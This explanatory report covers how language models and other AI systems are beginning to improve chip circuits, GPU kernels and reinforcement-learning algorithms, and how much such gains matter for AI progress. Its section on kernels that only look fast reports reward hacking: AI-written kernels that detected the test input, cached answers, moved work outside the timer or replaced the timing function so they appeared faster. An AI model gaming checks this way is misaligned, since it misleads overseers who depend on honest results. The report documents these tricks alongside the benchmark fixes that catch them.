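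OpenAI says the gains were equal to about a year of ordinary design progress and took less than five months. Taken literally, that is a speed-up of at least 2.4 times, but it applies only to improving these blocks, so AMD's GPU won't necessarily go on sale seven months sooner. The year is also an estimate of what engineers would have done, made by two companies that benefit from a large number. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy AMD's processors on a very large scale.

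AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence than the percentage. A faulty block in a flagship product would be extremely expensive, and AMD's engineers could compare the new circuits with their own. Google's use of AlphaChip layouts was similar evidence, but Google made both the tool and the chip, whereas AMD is taking the risk on an AI it did not build. Outsiders still can't repeat the comparison, because AMD's RTL is secret.

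### Designing a processor from a description

Improving a block is easier than designing one, because the old version shows what the new one should do. OpenAI tested its models on both tasks using PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores that follow RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

In the first task, the model received working RTL and had to increase the core's throughput, the work it does in a given time. In the second, it had to write the RTL from a specification. 凤凰网 reports 9,881 scored runs across different models, cores and budgets. With a budget of about 112,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores in the first task. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, the previous version.

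That last figure matters for self-improvement because the newer general model was also a better circuit designer. AlphaChip lacked this connection between better general models and better circuit design. But the figure is one result on one small core, and PicoRV32 has plenty of room for improvement because its designer wrote it to be small rather than fast. The same step between models might bring a much smaller gain on AMD's circuits.

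In the second task, where the models designed each core from its specification instead of improving an existing design, all five scored higher than they had in the first, on both cores. GPT-6.2 Astra's normalised scores averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. The scores were probably higher because, as OpenAI points out, a model that starts from the specification could leave out features such as performance counters and some additional instructions, and a core with fewer features is easier to make fast. The scores for the two tasks are therefore not comparable, and a high score in the second doesn't show that the new core could replace the old one in a product.

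OpenAI also wants future tests to limit area and to check timing after physical synthesis, which accounts for the positions of the gates. Otherwise, a model can make a design faster by using more silicon, or produce one that does more per clock cycle but is slower overall because its clock has to run more slowly. A core that completes 20% more instructions per cycle but needs a 25% slower clock does 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times as much work in the same time as before.

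Verkor, a startup that builds chip-design agents, went further in one respect, because its system designed a whole RISC-V processor from a 219-word specification. (An agent is a language model that works through a long task in many steps, using software tools.) Verkor tested the processor in simulation and did not have it built. The short specification is less remarkable than it sounds, because it relied on a long public manual that defines exactly what every RISC-V instruction must do, and the model had probably seen many open-source RISC-V cores in training. A company that needs a new kind of AI chip has no such manual, so someone has to decide what the chip should do, as OpenAI's engineers did for Jalapeño.

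### A benchmark that agents mostly fail

In October 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI agents for chip design, published a benchmark for such agents. The best agent scored 16.6%. At first sight, this seems inconsistent with the idea that language models already do expert work on commercial chips.

Part of the difference is that a benchmark score includes every failure, while OpenAI and AMD can discard any number of failed attempts to improve a circuit and keep the one that worked. The published figure is for the best block. A model that fails most of the time could still be very useful in this way. For example, an agent with a 16.6% chance of success at each independent attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 84% of the time.

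But this argument depends on two conditions that often don't hold. First, there must be a check that can identify the successful attempt. Equivalence checking does this for a rewritten multiplier by comparing it with the original. A new design has no original, so engineers have to write tests from the specification and may miss something. Second, failures must be due to chance. An average of 16.6% could also come from an agent that solves the same sixth of the problems every time, in which case more attempts would not help.

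The low score is therefore consistent with the AMD results. Language models are already useful where engineers have chosen a block, supplied a working version and set a goal that software can measure. The benchmark is a good reason not to assume they could do the rest of a design team's work.

The job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* seeks someone to build the infrastructure and tools that OpenAI's models need to design silicon. There would be less of this work to do if a model could complete the chip-design process on its own.

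### Language models and specialised placers

AlphaChip and the language models mostly do not compete. A change to the RTL produces a different netlist, which needs a new layout, so a company can use both. The gains may add up, but they may also interfere with each other. For example, a circuit with fewer gates is no improvement if the remaining gates need longer wires and the signals arrive late.

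The two kinds of system also suit different kinds of work. Placing macros involves hundreds of choices that are easy to score but hard to put into words, which suits a small network trained over many attempts. Rewriting a floating-point adder takes fewer choices, but each depends on knowing how adders work, what the surrounding code requires and which tricks engineers have used before. This suits language models, which have been trained on plenty of text about these things.

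On circuit-board routing, the specialised system CADET did better than the general model GPT-6 Astra in a small fraction of the time. A factory or design team that solves the same kind of problem every day has good reason to keep the specialised tool. For a one-off task, the general model is more useful than the benchmark scores suggest, because nobody has to collect training data and build a new system first.

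Outside researchers have tested AlphaChip, but nobody has similarly tested OpenAI's work on Jalapeño or AMD's GPU. The equivalence checks make it unlikely that the rewritten circuits are wrong, but the reported gains could shrink once others choose the baseline, as AlphaChip's did.

### From narrow tools to broad models

Kokotajlo's guess that chip optimisation was a job for narrow AI may still be true of placement, but it now looks wrong for RTL. The models that improved AMD's circuits are versions of the GPT models that people use to write emails, and they are useful for this work in large part because they know about programming and electronics.

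The next systems may be harder to classify as specialised or general. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes plans for a specialised model that will operate chip-design software. According to 凤凰网, it is meant to use these tools as a professional chip designer does. Its training and purpose would be specialised, like AlphaChip's, but its abilities would rest on a language model's general knowledge. If it does much better than ordinary GPT models at the same tasks, training for one field is still useful, though the advantage may last only a few months if the next general model soon catches up.

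Goldie and Mirhoseini, who worked on AlphaChip, left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate all of chip design and use the resulting chips to build better AI. The company's name refers to that loop. This is still only a plan, and the remaining difficulties in placement alone are a reason to be cautious about how soon it will work.

In one sense, narrow AI came first. Google taped out a processor with AlphaChip layouts in 2020, and OpenAI's models began work on Jalapeño in early 2025. But AI reached the other stages of design through language models, which companies had developed for other purposes, rather than through the gradual spread of narrow systems from placement. Within a couple of years, language models could work on RTL, checking and software. A forecast based on counting specialised tools like AlphaChip would have missed this progress.

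A language model that redesigns a multiplier still needs older tools, such as an equivalence checker to verify the result and a synthesis program to measure its area. Such tools have no general intelligence, and most are not AI at all. This is close to what Drexler described, except that one of the tools is now a general model, which can get better at circuits when its developers improve it for some other reason.

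## AI that improves training software and learning algorithms

Software gains reach AI research sooner than hardware gains because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Peddie writes in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño* that the chip project began in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in November 2025, and expects production to ramp up through 2027. A company can install a better program within days after it passes its tests, and the next training run benefits.

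A short delay doesn't make a loop, however. Two questions help show whether a loop is closed: whether the system that got better also did the improving, and whether the better version then found further gains that the old version would have missed with the same effort. The comparison matters because almost any search finds a little more if it runs longer. A fair test would give both versions the same program to improve and the same budget.

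### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs and automatic tests to choose among the results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. The starting program can be crude.
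2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with its scores, some other good versions and any background the engineer has provided.
3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of some lines to find and the lines that should replace them.
4. The software applies the edits and runs the scoring function. Cheap tests come first, so a program that crashes never reaches the expensive ones.
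5. The new version goes into the database with its scores, and the process returns to step 2.

The database also keeps good programs that work differently from the current best one. Without them, the search could get stuck on a design that no small edit improves, much as a placement program can get stuck on a mediocre layout.

The version of AlphaEvolve described in 2025 used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals quickly and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones. It needed only thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions and could change only one function at a time. Because there are so few proposals, engineers can use around 100 hours of computing time to test each one.

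The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications, and a method based on Strassen's work from 1969 takes 49. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve an ordinary program that searches for such methods. AlphaEvolve improved the program through 15 rounds of accumulated changes, and the improved program found a method that takes 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers.

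The researchers also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. Results got worse when the model had to start from the original program every time, and when the system used only a small language model. The second finding matters for self-improvement because it means that improving Gemini also improves AlphaEvolve.

The process still depends on people to decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The process also works only on tasks that software can score. The basic method is easy to copy, though. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

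### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

Google's data centres have to assign each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets priority.

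Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. A therefore scores higher. On B, the job would leave 18 cores free with only 2 gigabytes of memory, so few other jobs could use those cores.

AlphaEvolve developed the formula in a simulator built from records of past workloads. Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. This is unusually good evidence, because Google measured the gain on the real system, against the formula it had been using. Novikov and colleagues report that the new formula also beat a deep reinforcement learning approach and was easier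 to understand and debug.

The second result concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing it. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. (The 48-multiplication method played no part in this, since the kernel still does the same arithmetic.)

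Engineers timed the candidates on real TPUs and checked the final rule on matrix shapes held back from the search. Because AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, it could not break the arithmetic. The search took days, whereas such work used to take engineers several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

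AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32%. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. This kernel was for running a trained model on GPUs, and human experts confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input.

AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit is much weaker evidence. The change removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. But the synthesis software found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

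By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, describes an AlphaEvolve circuit in the next TPUs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon. He doesn't quantify the saving or make clear whether this is the circuit from 2025.

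Some outside customers report far larger gains than Google's 1% for Gemini. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, though its starting point was probably much less refined. A laboratory that already employs many kernel engineers should expect a gain closer to Google's.

Gemini models proposed the new tiling rule, and Google used it to train Gemini, so Gemini helped improve its own training. There is no good evidence that this improvement led to another. Later Gemini models have presumably made AlphaEvolve more effective, but a 1% saving in training time can explain very little of that. Google also gets the 1% and 0.7% gains only once, so it would need new discoveries to keep improving at that rate.

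### Why a faster block makes a slightly faster model

In August 2026, OpenAI reported a larger speed-up on its Jalapeño chip. It used its GPT-Astra model to write kernels for parts of GPT-OSS, a language model it had released for anyone to run. On selected blocks, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' kernels. OpenAI says these figures do not apply to the full model.

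The effect on the full model depends on how much of the running time the blocks take up. If they account for a share p of the time and become s times as fast, the whole model becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the blocks take 40% of the time and run 1.8 times as fast, their part shrinks from 40% to about 22%. The other 60% stays the same, so the model needs 82% of the original time and runs 1.22 times as fast.

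| Share of running time | Blocks 1.5 times as fast | Blocks 1.8 times as fast | Blocks take no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 1.55 | 5.00 |

The same formula applies to Google's numbers. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as fast, a 1% cut in training time implies that the kernel took up about 5% of that time, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved only about 5%.

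OpenAI's blocks may well take up more of the time, but OpenAI doesn't give their share. They include attention and the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text through a few of many small networks, and these parts account for much of a language model's computation. OpenAI also describes the blocks as "selected", so it's unclear how many others improved less or not at all. The human-written kernels, like Jalapeño's original circuits, were new and had not been refined much.

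The time saved on programming may matter more. OpenAI's team used GPT-Astra to get three language models that were not in the original plan for Jalapeño running at high performance within two months. Peddie says this took no kernel engineers, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's own. New chips often lack good software at first, so a tool that writes it quickly could make the hardware useful sooner.

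This loop was only partly complete in August. GPT-Astra had improved the kernels of a different model, GPT-OSS, and OpenAI did not plan to start using Jalapeño in its data centres until the end of 2026. If GPT-Astra's successors run on the chip with kernels that GPT-Astra wrote, they will cost less to run and can make more attempts at the next kernel, but they won't be any more skilled. Jalapeño is also a chip for running models, so faster kernels on it help training only indirectly.

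### Kernels that only look fast

As with circuit checks, a search for fast kernels tends to exploit any mistake in the test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found an example in a common benchmark of 250 kernel-writing problems. One problem asked for a kernel that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone, but all the numbers in the test were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed the test and appeared to be 374 times as fast as the standard software.

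To catch such tricks, the researchers also tested each kernel on negative, larger and very small numbers. They changed the baseline too, because the benchmark had left off a setting that lets programmers use modern Nvidia chips' special matrix-multiplication circuits for ordinary numbers. A model could seem to have written a much better kernel just by switching that setting on.

On the original test, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. With both corrections, the figure fell to 0.88, so the kernels were slower than what most engineers already use. None of the seven models reached 1. On problems that combine several operations, the fairer baseline accounted for nearly all of the drop.

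The lower figure understates how useful the models are in practice. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on about half of the problems, and an engineer can keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model five separate attempts and no chance to improve a kernel by timing and revising it, the method AlphaEvolve uses. They ran the tests in May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

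Systems that can revise their work find other loopholes. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken mostly from real AI models, lists several that its developers saw. Some kernels computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy during the timed runs. Others moved the work to a queue that the timer did not cover, or replaced the timing function. The benchmark now changes the inputs between runs and checks that the timer is intact, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline.

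It also calculates a lower limit on each kernel's running time, based on how fast the chip can do arithmetic and move data:

minimum time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations and move 8 trillion bytes per second. A kernel that needs 2 trillion operations and moves 8 billion bytes takes at least 2 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 1 for the data, so its minimum time is 2 milliseconds if the two overlap perfectly. A kernel that now takes 3 milliseconds can therefore become at most 1.5 times as fast, however good the AI that rewrites it. A larger gain would require a faster chip or a method that needs fewer operations. A claimed time below the limit suggests that the estimate or the kernel is wrong.

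The most convincing evidence for a faster kernel is a shorter run of the whole model, because a kernel that skips necessary computation will normally spoil the model's output. Google's 1% figure meets that standard, but OpenAI's does not because it covers only selected blocks. OpenAI does, however, have a strong reason to notice if its own models' output gets worse.

### Architecture search, an earlier attempt

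Before language models could write useful code, researchers tried to automate the design of neural networks. In neural architecture search, a program chooses the number, type and arrangement of a network's layers, trains that network and uses its accuracy to guide the next design.

A 2016 Google experiment used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. It tested 12,800 networks on a small image-recognition task, and the best had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people. Later searches produced more efficient networks, some of which went into products, but they did not lead to the rapid progress that had seemed possible.

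Automated searches for better network designs produced smaller gains than other advances, partly because people had already made most of the important decisions. They chose the building blocks and the ways to connect them, and within those limits many networks performed about equally well. Random search often came close to more sophisticated methods. Training thousands of networks in full was also too expensive, so researchers compared them using short runs or small datasets, and the network that did best in these tests was not always the best after full training. Larger gains came from more data, more computation and the transformer, which human researchers designed and today's language models still use.

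The search program also could not use its results to improve itself, because it designed image classifiers, which cannot design networks. Language models have partly removed the first limitation, because they can write new building blocks instead of choosing from a fixed set.

### How an outer process learns a learning rule

Reinforcement learning needs an update rule, which determines how an agent changes after each batch of experience. AlphaChip used PPO, a rule that people had devised. A 2025 paper in *Nature* by a Google DeepMind team described DiscoRL, a method for discovering such rules automatically. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

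Learning happens on two levels. On the inner level, many agents each play their own game. On the outer level, a second neural network, the meta-network, serves as the update rule for all of them. It uses an agent's predictions and rewards to produce targets, and the agent adjusts itself toward them. The meta-network starts with random settings, so its first targets are useless. The outer process measures how well the agents play after following the rule and adjusts the meta-network so that its next updates help them more.

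A toy example shows how the outer process improves a learning rule. Suppose an agent's behaviour depends on one number, x, which starts at 0, and its score is −(x − 10)². The rule increases x by 4k, where k is an adjustable number. If k is 1, x becomes 4 and the agent scores −36. If k is 1.1, x becomes 4.4 and the score rises to about −31.4. The outer process therefore increases k until it reaches 2.5, where x is 10 and the score is 0. DiscoRL adjusts a whole network in the same way, by calculating how a small change to each of the network's settings would affect the agents' later performance. A rule that suits one game may fail in another, so DiscoRL combines the results from many agents.

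The agents also make some predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. In older methods, people decide what an agent should predict, such as the total reward it can expect. Here the meta-network can learn how to use these predictions. Oh and colleagues found that some came to signal upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would soon become.

The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games, a long-standing research benchmark. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86, higher than any earlier rule designed by people. The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human games tester.

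The team used those games to discover Disco57, so a stricter test is how well it trains new agents on other tasks. It did well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. The team then added both to the tasks used for discovery and produced a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, a survival game, NetHack, a dungeon game with very complicated rules, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat the best existing methods or came close to them, and they worked for agents much larger than those used in discovery.

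*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), by some of the same researchers, described an earlier system that learned a rule from toy tasks and applied it to Atari. The later work used far more varied games and far more computation. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, according to Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026).

Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tested Disco103 on six small tasks against DQN, a method from 2015. Disco103 beat DQN on only two. In the lunar-landing game, agents trained with DQN scored 188 on average, compared with 94 for Disco103. The conditions were very different from those at Google DeepMind. The agents were small, read numbers instead of images, and on the Atari games trained for a small fraction of the usual time. The result shows that a discovered rule can lose its advantage outside the conditions that produced it, though it doesn't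 contradict the benchmark scores. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether Disco103 still works when an agent has to cooperate with a partner that is also learning.

Gaspard's own experiment replaced games with 16 random neural networks that generate states and rewards, to reduce the compute needed to discover a learning rule. It used 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule outperformed the untrained one on all 26 test games, but DQN scored higher than the discovered rule on all six tasks designed by people.

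DiscoRL looks closer to self-improvement than a faster kernel does because it improves learning, but the agents it trains play games and don't search for update rules. People designed the outer process, which stayed the same while the inner rule improved. Disco103's improvement came from adding 46 more training environments, and Oh and colleagues don't describe Disco57 as helping with the search, so this isn't a case of one discovered rule helping to find the next. If a discovered rule worked well for training language models, those models could in turn write a better outer process, but the published tests cover only games and puzzles.

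### Language models that write rewards and learning algorithms

A reinforcement learning system also needs a reward, and writing a good one by hand is difficult. If a robot gets a reward only when it lifts a cube, it may never succeed by chance and so never learn. If it also gets a reward for being near the cube, it may learn to stay there without lifting it. An engineer usually has to try several combinations of rewards.

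In 2023, researchers from Nvidia and several universities released Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 reads the code of a simulated task and writes several reward functions. The researchers trained a robot with each one, returned the results to GPT-4 and asked for better versions. The final reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks tested.

A successor, *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), lets a language model change much more. It divides a reinforcement learning program into five parts, including reward processing, the prediction targets and the formula for improving the policy. The model first changes one part at a time, making more attempts where changes have helped, and then revises several parts together. The researchers judge each new algorithm by the task's original score, so the model cannot succeed by writing a reward that is easy to collect.

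Testing takes the most computation, because each candidate has to train an agent. Every candidate gets a short run, the promising ones get longer runs, and only five get the full training, three times each. In one set of experiments this took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for testing all 230 candidates in full.

The new algorithms beat the originals on all 26 combinations of task and method. For SAC, a common method for controlling robots, the median gain over the researchers' own basic version was 39.8%. But when they started from strong open-source versions, the median gain on nine tasks fell to 2.6%.

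On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the language model raised the basic algorithm's score from 5,094 to 9,054. Despite this 78% gain, the result was still worse than the open-source version written by people, which scored 11,002. When the model started from the open-source version, it raised the score only to 11,065.

Even the small gains may be partly luck. Li and colleagues chose each winner using the same three training runs that supplied its reported score, which favours programs that happened to do well in those runs. Scores can vary widely between runs. On a task in which a robot arm picks up an object, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9. Still, starting from the strong version brought a 27% gain on one task and 20% on two others, and some changes recurred across searches. Sixteen of the 17 SAC winners, for example, had adopted an error measure that gives less weight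 to extreme errors, which is more likely to be a real improvement than the result of a lucky run.

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms With Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and Hennes (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games in which several players each have hidden information.

The algorithms in RLDiscover trained simulated robots, cars and simple game players, not the language model that wrote them. They could be applied to language models, because developers also use PPO, one of the methods that RLDiscover improved, to train those models. For self-improvement, an improved PPO would first have to work at the much larger scale of language model training and produce a more capable model. That model would then have to write a better learning algorithm than its predecessor could, given the same starting code and number of attempts.

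## From a better chip design to a more capable model

A smaller multiplier leads to a better AI model only if the gain carries through each step of the loop, from the circuit to the whole chip, to a laboratory's computation and then to what its models can do. OpenAI described its own version of the loop as a flywheel when it announced Jalapeño in June 2026. In that version, better models also become better products, and the revenue pays for the next generation of hardware. Each step is plausible, but a 10% gain in a circuit can shrink to about 1% before it reaches a model.

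### From one circuit to the whole chip

OpenAI estimates that its models made Jalapeño's matrix unit about 10% smaller. If the unit fills 30% of the chip's area, the change frees about 3% of that area.

Engineers can leave the chip 3% smaller and get about 3% more chips from each silicon wafer, or they can fill the saved space with more matrix circuits. Filling the space gives the matrix unit 11% more capacity for about the same power, if power falls in proportion to area.

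The extra arithmetic capacity helps only when arithmetic limits the chip's speed. This is the case during prefill, the phase in which a language model processes the user's whole prompt. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. OpenAI explains that memory speed is the tighter limit during decode, because the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory repeatedly. If arithmetic limits half of the running time, 11% more arithmetic capacity makes the chip 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.11) ≈ 1.05 times as fast.

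That is a 5% gain in work per watt. If the engineers had instead lowered the chip's power by 5%, the whole system's power would have fallen by less than 3%. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), the chip analysis that SemiAnalysis published after its laboratory visit, puts the power draw of a 128-chip system at roughly 160 kilowatts. The chips' own rated power adds up to only 90 kilowatts.

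A better chip design also doesn't improve the older chips a laboratory already owns. If the improved chip supplies a fifth of the laboratory's computation, making it 5% better adds 1% to the total.

### Jalapeño's measured performance

A new chip design can gain far more than one improved circuit. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's chips when each system was set to process the most text per second. OpenAI tested three openly available models and divided the results by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

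| Model | Nvidia chip | Tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño / Nvidia | Ratio per watt | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

Multiplying each result by the chip's rated power gives the work per chip. On the two larger models, one Jalapeño did less than one GB300, though on half the power. A company with a fixed supply of electricity therefore gains a lot from Jalapeño, while one with spare electricity and too few chips might prefer the GB300. (A GB300 package contains two large computing dies and Jalapeño has one, so Jalapeño keeps its lead per die.)

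Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests used single requests of a standard length, which are easier to tune for than the long exchanges of a working agent. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer comparison, since it and Jalapeño both use HBM4, the latest type of high-bandwidth memory. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best published results from July, but about the same number per dollar.

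Nvidia's chips can use multi-token prediction, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, but Jalapeño did not yet use it. Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 narrowed from about 1.7 to about 1.5 when OpenAI compared it with a GB300 that used this method, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The lead may well grow again once Jalapeño gets the same feature.

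### How much of the gain came from AI

OpenAI's language models helped design Jalapeño, but nobody has measured how much of the chip's advantage is due to them. It has faster memory than the Nvidia chips in the table and is made with a newer manufacturing process. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by the chip research firm TechInsights, examines architectural decisions as a possible source of its efficiency. One of these was to pair each group of cores with its own slice of memory, so that data travels a shorter distance.

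OpenAI's estimates of the area that AI saved in the vector and matrix units range from 8% to 13%. It gave the 8% figure when it presented the chip in August. By the arithmetic above, savings of this size give the whole chip an advantage of only a few per cent, so the circuits that AI improved can account for only a small part of the total advantage of 50% to 90%.

AI may have contributed more through software. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks as the team tuned its programs. They credit Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for much of how fast the software work went. OpenAI could measure this contribution by running the same chip with kernels written only by people. AI may also have helped finish the chip sooner. If the same design had arrived two years later, it would have looked ordinary, because its rivals would have had newer memory too.

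### How a chip for running models can help to train them

Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Axios also reports that OpenAI said in June it was considering its own chips for training too.

A more efficient inference chip can still free electricity for training. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its electricity to run models and 40% to train them. If it moves all its inference to chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt, the same inference takes 40% of the electricity, leaving 60% for training. In this example, the electricity available for training also grows 1.5 times. Training gets the full benefit only if the laboratory can buy more training chips to use that electricity and doesn't use it to serve more customers instead. The second condition may be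 hard to meet. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Axios that the company needed the chips so badly that it could not imagine selling them to others.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so training includes running the model. A chip like Jalapeño could produce the attempts while other chips adjust the model. If producing the attempts uses 70% of the training energy and becomes 1.5 times as energy-efficient, the same energy supports 1/(0.3 + 0.7/1.5) ≈ 1.3 times as much training.

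More attempts also let a model learn from harder problems, because training has nothing to reinforce unless at least one attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, 100 attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, and 150 attempts will 78% of the time. Shan and colleagues report that people at OpenAI are interested in how to use a million attempts together, which cheaper inference would make more affordable.

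Cheaper inference also lets researchers run more agents that write code and carry out experiments. None of this is certain to happen with Jalapeño, though. The first use OpenAI has announced for it is answering customers' queries.

### From computation to capability

More computation makes models better, but with sharply diminishing returns. When researchers train language models of different sizes, they generally find that the models' error in predicting text falls as a power of the computation spent on training. A simplified version of the relationship is

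error = k·C^(−α)

where C is the computation, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α is 0.05, for example, 1% more computation lowers the error by 0.05%, 50% more lowers it by 2%, and ten times as much lowers it by 11%.

However, prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do. A small improvement can matter a lot in a long task, where one mistake may ruin the result. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake 13% of the time. If its reliability per step rises to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. This makes it hard to predict how much capability will come from more computation, which is one of the few stages between a better chip and a more capable model where a gain can grow.

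We can also measure a gain by how long the laboratory would otherwise have waited for the same computation. If the laboratory's supply of computation doubles every year, 1% more saves about five days and 50% more saves about seven months. By this measure, a smaller matrix unit hardly matters, but a new chip as good as Jalapeño matters considerably once it supplies most of a company's computation.

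Neither calculation accounts for the quality of the research, which also affects how much a laboratory gains from more computation. A laboratory with 50% more computation can run more experiments and may find a better way to train, which could improve a model more than a larger training run would. But it may also run more experiments of the same kind and learn little.

### How much time faster design can save

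Faster design also helps by bringing a chip out sooner. Amdahl's law, used earlier to calculate how a faster kernel affects a whole model, also applies to a project's schedule. The overall speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the project's time that AI automates and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If macro placement takes 6 weeks of a 104-week project, doing it twice as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.03. Placing the macros instantly would raise that factor to 104/98 = 1.06, the most any placement tool could achieve.

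Published accounts of Jalapeño's schedule start from different points. OpenAI's nine-month figure covers only the time from the first RTL to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. First deployment, at the end of 2026, comes about 29 months after that start, and most of the output, due at the end of 2027, comes after about 41.

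The table gives the speed-up if AI shortened or removed parts of this schedule and everything else took as long as before.

| Change to the schedule | Speed-up to first deployment | Speed-up to most of the output |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out takes half as long | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| First RTL to tape-out takes no time | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Everything before tape-out takes no time | 2.23 | 1.64 |

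Even if OpenAI had started with a finished design on the first day, it would have reached its first working systems only about 2.2 times as fast. AI might also shorten some of the 13 months after tape-out, which include testing and software development as well as manufacturing, but they can also include a second round of manufacturing. By August 2026, a revised version of Jalapeño was already in the factory, with about 25% better performance per watt than the samples OpenAI had tested.

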